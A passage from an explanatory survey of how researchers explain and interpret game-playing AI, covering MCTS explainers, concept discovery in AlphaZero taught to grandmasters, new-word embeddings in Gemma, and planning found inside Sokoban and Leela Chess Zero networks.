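2. The program turns the question into a formula. Here it is AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a), which requires the estimated time to be no later than the requested pickup time plus an allowed margin.
3. The program checks the formula at every node of the tree and records the size of each violation, for example the number of minutes late.
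4. It puts the results into a prepared text.

One sample answer about a drop-off time was based on about 150 simulated futures. In about 10% of cases, it predicted a delay of 19 to 27 minutes, averaging 23, because the vehicle would probably make four other stops first. When the dispatcher asks why another vehicle wasn't chosen, the program checks whether that vehicle would be too full or too late. If the search neglected that vehicle, the dispatcher can ask for more detail, and the program runs further simulations from there.

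The logic is exact but applies only to the tree, so a formula that holds there could still fail in a future the search didn't explore. The program also calculates the percentages from the nodes in the tree, and MCTS adds more nodes where the results look good. A dispatcher will naturally read "10%" as the chance of a late arrival, but the true chance could be quite different.

An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate explanations in five routing scenarios, comparing written answers with a map of the vehicles and a diagram of the search tree. On average, they preferred the written answers in every scenario for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the program's reliability. Answers to all three types of question scored between 4.28 and 4.35 out of 5 for having enough detail.

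These are good ratings, and it is useful to know that participants disliked the tree diagram even though about 60% of them had at least a basic knowledge of MCTS. But the study only asked for opinions and didn't test whether participants could spot a bad assignment or predict the next one.

### Adding proof and context

An ordinary MCTS tree contains little besides visit counts and average values. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) noticed that common improvements to the search record other facts that an explainer could use. They built their explainer into Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. The improvements need no game-specific knowledge, so the explainer can describe moves in games that no expert has studied.

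The most useful addition is a pair of bounds on each move, giving the best and worst results still possible. When the two are equal, the search has proved the result. In a Breakthrough position, the average result of one move corresponded to a win probability of about 73%, but the bounds showed that the move was a certain win in two turns, and the explainer reported this. A user can check the claim by going through the opponent's replies, because this part of the tree is a proof that doesn't depend on any estimate.

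Other improvements record how well a move does on average wherever it occurs in the simulations, and how well it does as a reply to the opponent's previous move. In a second Breakthrough position, the chosen move scored only 0.28 on the first measure, against 0.50 for an alternative, but 0.72 on the second, against 0.48. A learner can conclude that the move is usually poor but works well as a reply to the opponent's last move. This is closer to a reason a teacher might give, although the learner still has to work out why the reply is good.

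More data can also make an explanation worse. In one position from Gomoku, or five in a row, the explainer described the game as balanced but reported that 89 of the 221 possible moves were "highly likely" wins. The search had run only 4,671 simulations, so these moves probably looked like wins after a few lucky results. The explainer correctly stated that the program chose a different move because of another statistic, but a beginner would reasonably ask why it didn't play one of the 89. Kowalski and colleagues present such examples as a proof of concept and, like Baier and Kaisers, report no trial with users.

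### Answers from a language model

Prepared questions and formulas need rewriting for each new problem. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using a language model. The user asks a question in ordinary words, and the model identifies the type of question and the position, move or sequence of moves it concerns. A separate check, using hand-written rules and a person's help, determines whether the recorded tree has enough evidence. If it doesn't, MCTS runs more simulations from the relevant position. The model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

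The test problem was FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent often moves in a direction it didn't choose. Lu and colleagues wrote 21 questions and marked the correct interpretation of each:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identify the position | 20 of 21 |
| Identify the move | 15 of 21 |
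| Identify the sequence of moves | 19 of 21 |
| Decide whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 |

They also checked whether each final answer mentioned the agent's move, the risk and, where relevant, the move the user had asked about. In their table, 15 of the 21 answers passed every check. However, an answer can mention all of these and still be wrong. The paper's example, which explains why the agent moved left, gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so moving down would be safer according to the first figure but more dangerous according to the second. The answer also leaves out one of the agent's four possible moves.

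Lu and colleagues used Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, so a newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A program could also check every number in the answer against the tree. Neither change would help if the numbers in the tree were wrong.

### When the estimates are wrong

Every explainer above treats the values in the tree as evidence. In AlphaGo, half the weight in each value comes from the value network, which reduces a position to one number without any explanation. Later programs rely on such networks even more. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, an AlphaZero-style search uses only the network to evaluate a position, unless the game has ended.

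Suppose the network overrates a certain kind of position by 0.3. If every line below a move stops at a position of that kind, the move's Q is also 0.3 too high, and averaging a thousand simulations won't correct the error. An explainer can therefore describe the tree accurately and still give a bad reason for the move. To explain the network's evaluations, someone would have to look inside the network, as researchers did when they searched AlphaZero for chess concepts.

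Game four against Lee shows how this can happen. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. Google put the chance of a human playing Lee's move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37. A low prior would have made the search less likely to examine the move in advance. Asking "what if Lee plays there?" could have prompted further simulations and perhaps exposed the problem.

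But neglect explains only part of the mistake, because AlphaGo could search the position properly once Lee's stone was on the board. Hassabis said that the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chances at around 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. For several moves, a faithful explanation would have been that AlphaGo was winning. DeepMind's programmers weren't well placed to object. They said in NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) that they weren't good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses. Wikipedia reports that Aja Huang, who worked on AlphaGo, announced in June 2016 that the team had fixed the fault and that the program would now keep its advantage in the same position.

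A program's networks can also contradict each other. In 2023 Niko Grupen, Bart Selman and colleagues found that in many positions AlphaZero's policy favoured one move while its value estimates favoured another. The value estimates could also be inconsistent and generalise poorly even when the policy played perfectly. A change to the training reduced the disagreement by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%. If the policy finds the right move but the value estimates are poor, an explanation based on the move's consequences may be wrong. This matters because people tend to assume that a program chose a move for its good consequences.

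Programs much stronger than AlphaGo still make large errors of judgement. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat one of them, KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games while KataGo was searching at superhuman strength, although it didn't play Go well by ordinary standards. It let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same attack worked on other top programs, and extra training against it didn't remove the weakness.

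An explanation of KataGo's search tree just before its position collapsed would have been based on thousands of simulations in which it was winning. Wang and colleagues found the flaw by searching for an opponent that could exploit it, and that opponent's winning games revealed a pattern simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the pattern and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

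## AlphaZero: finding new chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Researchers have looked inside game-playing networks to find out why they value positions as they do. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is a good subject because it learned chess only by playing against itself. If its network contains concepts that chess players use, it didn't copy them from human games, and it may also contain concepts that players don't have.

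### Probing for familiar concepts

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a long list of numbers called activations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a simple formula could recover familiar chess concepts from these numbers.

Here, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and another scores king safety. McGrath and colleagues took some of these functions from Stockfish 8, an engine whose programmers built in human chess knowledge, and wrote 116 more themselves.

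They then trained a linear probe for each concept. A linear probe multiplies each activation z by a weight w and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b to make the squared error small on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. AlphaZero's network doesn't change while the probe is trained. The probe is then scored on positions that weren't used in training, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant guess.

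A probe has so many weights that it might learn to compute a concept itself instead of detecting it in the network. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights, and both kinds did poorly on many concepts. Scores for probes on AlphaZero itself stayed low until about 32,000 of its million training steps, and after that they rose quickly through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers. So the network had learned to encode something close to these concepts without human examples.

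McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, after 128,000 training steps the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. King safety and mobility became important later than material. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero and found a similar order. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik put down to a better grasp of material. In the next two comparisons, the main difference was king safety.

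However, a probe can find only a concept that somebody has written down as a function. The scores also stopped rising about halfway through the network, and late in training, Stockfish's measure of material became harder to predict from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into patterns without using labels, but couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain the information, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move.

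### Turning lines of play into a vector

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, took up the question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They published a revised account as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

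They represented a concept as a vector v, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, written v · z, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The weights of a probe form the same kind of vector, but training a probe requires positions that somebody has labelled. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search in place of the labels:

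1. They looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker one. Whatever separates the two is something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. They ran MCTS from each position and took the line AlphaZero chose, along with inferior lines that had lower values or fewer visits. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them could be arbitrary.
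3. They recorded the activations after each move in both lines.
4. They looked for the smallest vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the inferior ones at every step.

The last step is this optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, which has T moves. The list zₜ,ⱼ⁻ comes from the same depth in an inferior line that branches off at move j. The last branching point, J, is usually T − 5, so that each inferior line is long enough to compare. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

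The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to make v sparse, meaning that most of its entries are exactly zero. As written, though, an all-zero v meets every constraint and has the smallest possible sum, so a working version must require the chosen line to beat the alternatives by some margin.

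Suppose a layer has only three activations and the margin is 1:

| | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 5, 2) | (2.5, 4, 2) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| After two moves | (1, 6, 4) | (1.5, 5, 3) | (−0.5, 1, 1) |

The answer is v = (0, 1, 0), which scores the chosen line higher by exactly 1 both times. No smaller vector works, because no activation differs by more than 1. In this example the "concept" is just the second activation, and someone would still have to find out what that activation means in chess.

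The problem is much harder in a real layer. One layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, while a line of 20 moves gives at most a few hundred constraints, so a great many vectors satisfy them. The sparsest of these may reflect a chance feature of one position. Adding more inferior lines rules out some of the vectors, but most of the selection happens afterwards.

### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

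The first filter tests whether a vector helps teach another network. Schut and colleagues collected positions in which the vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above an inferior one, and called them prototypes. They used as the student the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's on less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's policy on some of the prototypes, then counted how often the two versions' top moves matched on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

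For the remaining concepts, the student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good training material in general, and the student's progress isn't clear evidence that it learned one particular concept.

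The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues took activations from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games, and found the main directions in which each set varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k human directions and from the first k AlphaZero directions. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

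Here, "new" means only that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a player might already know the idea but rarely get to use it. Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical test because any description in words makes a new idea sound like an old one.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search in a similar way. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. The boards in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in human games, so the extra directions must come from how the network processes them. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. But a direction can be unusual without being useful, and games between weak programs might also produce directions that are rare in grandmaster chess.

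### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each had won a world title, in classical, blitz or women's classical chess. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved puzzles made from the prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
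3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including repeats, and no two players had the same set of concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
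|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The fourth player's second score may be a misprint for 7 of 16, or 44%. Schut and colleagues gave 44% in the preprint, and the 6-percentage-point gain given in the journal article also fits that score. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

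In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the detour only appeared to waste time. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice beside its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, and went from solving none of four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four.

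The players called various ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one said that a solution was hard to spot even after seeing it. The grandmaster who commented on the quiet queen move was more specific, explaining that it stopped a knight from jumping forward, defended a pawn, and put the queen on a better square for the later pawn sacrifice. A chess teacher would give the same kind of explanation, but it covers only one move. To recognise a third puzzle of the same kind, a player would need to know what the first two have in common.

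### Did the concepts do the teaching?

With so few puzzles, luck could explain much of the gain. The first player gave five of the 11 extra correct answers, and the other players went from 13 of 40 correct to 19 of 39. Scores changed on ten concepts. If the teaching had no effect and each of these scores was equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would go up about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. This standard error seems too small. The score changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises, three zeros and two falls, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so the evidence favours some improvement but is much weaker than it would be with a standard error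 of 0.12. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

Even if the players did improve, they may have learned something other than the concepts. The puzzles came from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the natural move was often wrong. A player who notices this in the second phase can do better in the third by distrusting natural moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed players to look for complicated, counterintuitive ideas, but reply that grandmasters do this anyway and are probably less susceptible to priming than weaker players. That's plausible, but the first player's rise from zero to five is also what one would expect if the player had just noticed that natural moves were often wrong.

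The grandmaster study had no control group to settle the matter. When Schut and colleagues taught the student network, they compared prototypes with random positions, but every grandmaster studied prototypes of the concepts that appeared in the final test. If some players had studied AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and then solved puzzles for another, comparing their results with the other players' would have shown how much it mattered that the concepts matched. Randomly allocating puzzles to phases guards against someone deliberately putting easier ones at the end, but with only four puzzles per concept, it can't guarantee that the phases were equally difficult.

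Schut and colleagues spread the players across as many concepts as possible because world-class players have little time, each puzzle takes a lot of analysis, and nobody knew in advance which concepts people could learn. They have published all the puzzles, so other researchers could run the missing comparison on other players. But they haven't released AlphaZero or its games, which makes it much harder to check how they found the concepts.

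It would also help to know whether the same concepts appear when AlphaZero trains again from scratch. McGrath and colleagues found that separate training runs led to very different preferences in the Ruy Lopez opening. The network from one run gave a knight move a probability of 93%, while the network from another gave it 6%, although top players consider that move and the main alternative about equally good. Some differences between AlphaZero and people may also be arbitrary results of a particular training run.

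### What the vectors mean

The players saw only examples chosen using the vector, without the vector itself or a definition, and had to find the common idea themselves. Chess teachers often work this way, with sets of puzzles on one theme, and it avoids the risk of a bad verbal explanation. But a player could get the puzzles right using a different idea from the one the vector represents, if it represents a single idea at all.

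Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of the concepts. They describe the one in the bishop and queen puzzles as using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses and reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. Many good chess plans fit that description. Schut and colleagues say it may not fully capture the concept and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles share.

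They also measured how each new vector relates to vectors for known concepts. The bishop-and-queen concept was linked to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. Both make sense for these puzzles, since the plans gain space and win back material later. But both are common in chess, and the links don't show what is new about the combination.

The descriptions would be easier to trust if players could use them to predict which unfamiliar positions the vector selects. If players using a description did no better than chance, it would be wrong or too vague to use.

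Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from human players more in when it applies ideas than in which ideas it has. Players learn which plans suit which positions, and can miss good moves out of habit. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If this is right, a list of named concepts would miss much of what AlphaZero could teach, and players would benefit more from examples that show where familiar habits fail. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson, so they can see why their preferred plan doesn't work.

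### Sparse autoencoders on chess networks

Schut and colleagues had to solve a separate optimisation problem for every vector. Sparse autoencoders, which later researchers have applied to chess, find thousands of candidate concepts at once. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes how they work. A small network turns a list of activations into a new list, z, and is trained to rebuild the original from z. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z, so only a few entries of z are active at a time. Each entry is called a feature, and a feature is interpretable if its value corresponds to the presence or absence of a single concept. The method doesn't guarantee this. Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

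*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that in 2024 Poupart applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Poupart compared features from the best lines with features from inferior ones, the same contrast that is central to Schut and colleagues' method. Researchers outside DeepMind can check the results because Leela's network is public.

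A feature is easier to interpret if it is tied to a place on the board. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a network design that keeps a separate set of activations for each square, and trains a transcoder on Maia-3, a network of this design. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces a layer's calculation instead of its activations. Many of the transcoder's 8,192 features corresponded to tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. These features were most active on the squares involved in the tactic, so a person can see which pieces a feature concerns without guessing from whole positions.

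Every club player knows forks and pins. The Maia networks learned to predict human moves, so they are more likely to contain human concepts than new ones. Players can also recognise a fork at a glance because they already have a word for it. A feature for something that players have never noticed would produce a set of puzzling boards, much like the prototypes the grandmasters saw. The developers illustrated the first 20 features from each layer, but somebody still has to look through the thousands of others.

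### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should routinely coin new terms for concepts that no existing term fits. The proposal draws on both AlphaZero studies, which Kim also worked on. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of a move that may come from a general idea people still have no name for.

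Their case rests on how people use words to communicate. Two grandmasters can discuss a game quickly because they share terms like "fork" and "pin", which chess players developed over many games and conversations. A useful word is general enough to apply often but specific enough to tell the listener something. An exact account of every calculation in a network is too specific to apply often, while "AlphaZero will give up material for a better position" is too general to help anyone predict when it will. A new word can also be combined with existing ones, as "house" and "boat" are in "houseboat".

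New words may also keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would mark the label as the machine's version of sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues agree that a longer description in ordinary words could exist for any concept, but think using it instead of a new label would make reasoning too cumbersome. They also reject the idea that better models will converge on human concepts by themselves, since a system that outperforms people probably does so partly by using concepts people don't have. They accept that a new label doesn't make anyone understand the concept behind it, and say the learner must also be able to grasp the concept. They cite the grandmaster study as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien,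 but learnable", a stronger conclusion than the study's results support.

Their experiment used Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each training example contained a prompt with the new word, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training made the preferred answers more likely. Because the rest of the model didn't change, it behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent.

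Two of the three words carried a human concept to the machine:

- For length, a new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". The ordinary model never met the length limits in the test, whereas many of its answers did with the new word.
- For diversity, the task was to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found a number chosen at random. Purely random guessing would reach 69% after ten. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

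The third word went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. Hewitt and colleagues then trained the word's embedding on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word stood for whatever Gemma scores highly. They used the new word to ask for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers, generated 50 of each, and had Gemma score them. The averages were 3.8 and 3.2.

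Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when they asked for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, but refused to write an extremely bad one because it said the recipe might be unsafe. The answers Gemma scored lowest were often refusals. People can therefore learn something about Gemma's standards from the word, though they could have learned this by reading the scored answers.

The same method wouldn't work directly on AlphaZero, which takes chess positions as input, not words. Someone would first have to connect its concept vectors to a language model, then check that players who learned the new words could recognise the concepts in fresh positions. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a word changed what Gemma wrote, not whether people understood it, and a word can pass that test before anyone knows what it means.

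## Sokoban and chess networks: finding plans inside a neural network

AlphaGo and AlphaZero use a separate search program that records the moves it tries in a tree, which can then be summarised. A neural network can also choose a move without tree search, but it may still work through future moves in its internal calculations. The only record of such a plan is the network's activations, so researchers have to find the plan there before they can explain the move. They have tried this with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and with one that plays chess.

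### An agent that plays better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Like Go, Sokoban is PSPACE-hard when the board can be any size.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The network had no search program and no explicit model of what its actions do, and learned only from rewards. Each of its three layers keeps 32 "channels", grids with one number per square. The network updates each number mainly from the numbers on the same square and neighbouring squares. It runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a "tick". The numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue an earlier calculation.

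After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99% of the ordinary test levels. Guez and colleagues then made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which improved its results by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network didn't benefit from waiting. They count this benefit, learning from limited data and coping with new levels as signs of planning. But all three signs concern behaviour, and a network that had learned many rules of thumb might show them too, if the rules took several ticks to apply.

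### Arrows on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in an agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the agent would store two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
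- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, like those used on AlphaZero, to predict these values from the 32 activations at a single square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each fact at the square it concerns.

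The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that didn't work and then switched to a longer one. In another, a box's route switched to a different target. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

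The arrows also predict moves far in advance. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on a hard set of levels. The F1 score, which is high only if most of the predicted arrows are right and few real ones are missing, was 86.4% for box movements and 72.3% for the agent's movements. The box probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

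Taufeeque and colleagues also used the probes to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. They found that its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, with an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments, and that they improved faster while it walked. Forcing the agent to wait six steps first removed about 75% of the early circles. The circles give the network time to finish its plan, although someone who watched only the moves would take them for mistakes.

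### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along that route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they repeated it with randomly initialised probes:

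| Route changed | Probe used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These levels were handmade for the purpose. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed one arrow at a time in the hard levels, the results were weaker. Changing a box arrow had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted as a success. For the agent's own arrows, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

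The agent's arrows therefore seem to control its behaviour in one study but hardly matter in the other. The later work on individual channels suggests this is because information about the agent's route affects its moves only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In the handmade levels for the agent's route, it had to walk some distance before reaching any boxes.

### How a plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of it. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. By examining the weights between channels, they worked out how the network builds a route:

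1. Start. The network activates path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. Extend. One set of weights copies the activation to the next square in the same direction, and a weaker set allows a turn.
3. Prune. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can emerge.
4. Choose. When two directions compete for a square, each reduces the other's activation, and the stronger one wins.

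Suppose a box needs six pushes to the right. At first, only the squares for the first and last pushes are active. One extension adds the second and fifth, and another completes the route. Building the route from the box alone would take five extensions.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. They also made the negative numbers at obstacles positive, which prevented the pruning in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves but only 48.9% in channels for moves coming up soon.

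The mechanism also suggests that the agent could be made to choose the longer of two routes. The agent normally takes the shorter one because its two ends meet sooner, but the channels don't seem to record a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore gave the network two partly built routes, of 13 and seven squares, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one, which someone who had only watched the agent play would probably not have predicted. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

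On large boards, the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares because the network was trained on small ones. The researchers partly fixed this by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level that it had failed. The agent still failed on much larger levels, and larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic.

The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a tiny change to an obstacle can alter the plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension weights in four more networks trained from scratch, so the main mechanism isn't an accident of one training run.

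### Looking ahead in chess

The chess studies use Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines only the policy network, which has a rating above 2600 on Lichess even without search. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 "attention heads", which carry information from one square to another.

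In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network uses the checkmate to choose the knight move, information stored at h4 should already affect that choice in the puzzle's starting position.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
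2. Change a small detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changes. Run the network again and save its activations.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much less likely the network is to choose the correct move.

The researchers picked changes that had a large effect on Leela but little effect on a weaker network. This makes the results less likely to come from simple features that both networks detect.

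The effect is the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching layer 10 at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

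One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. A head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight for this pair lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

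They then trained a probe to predict the third move. It gives each square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

Here h_y is the list of activations at y, and h₁ is the list at the first move's landing square. Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe predicts the square with the highest score as the landing square. A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from. Accuracy reached 92%, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

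Jenner and colleagues got these results on about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, and nobody knows how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

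### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela's network may find the right continuation and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an earlier layer had the correct answer but the final output was wrong.

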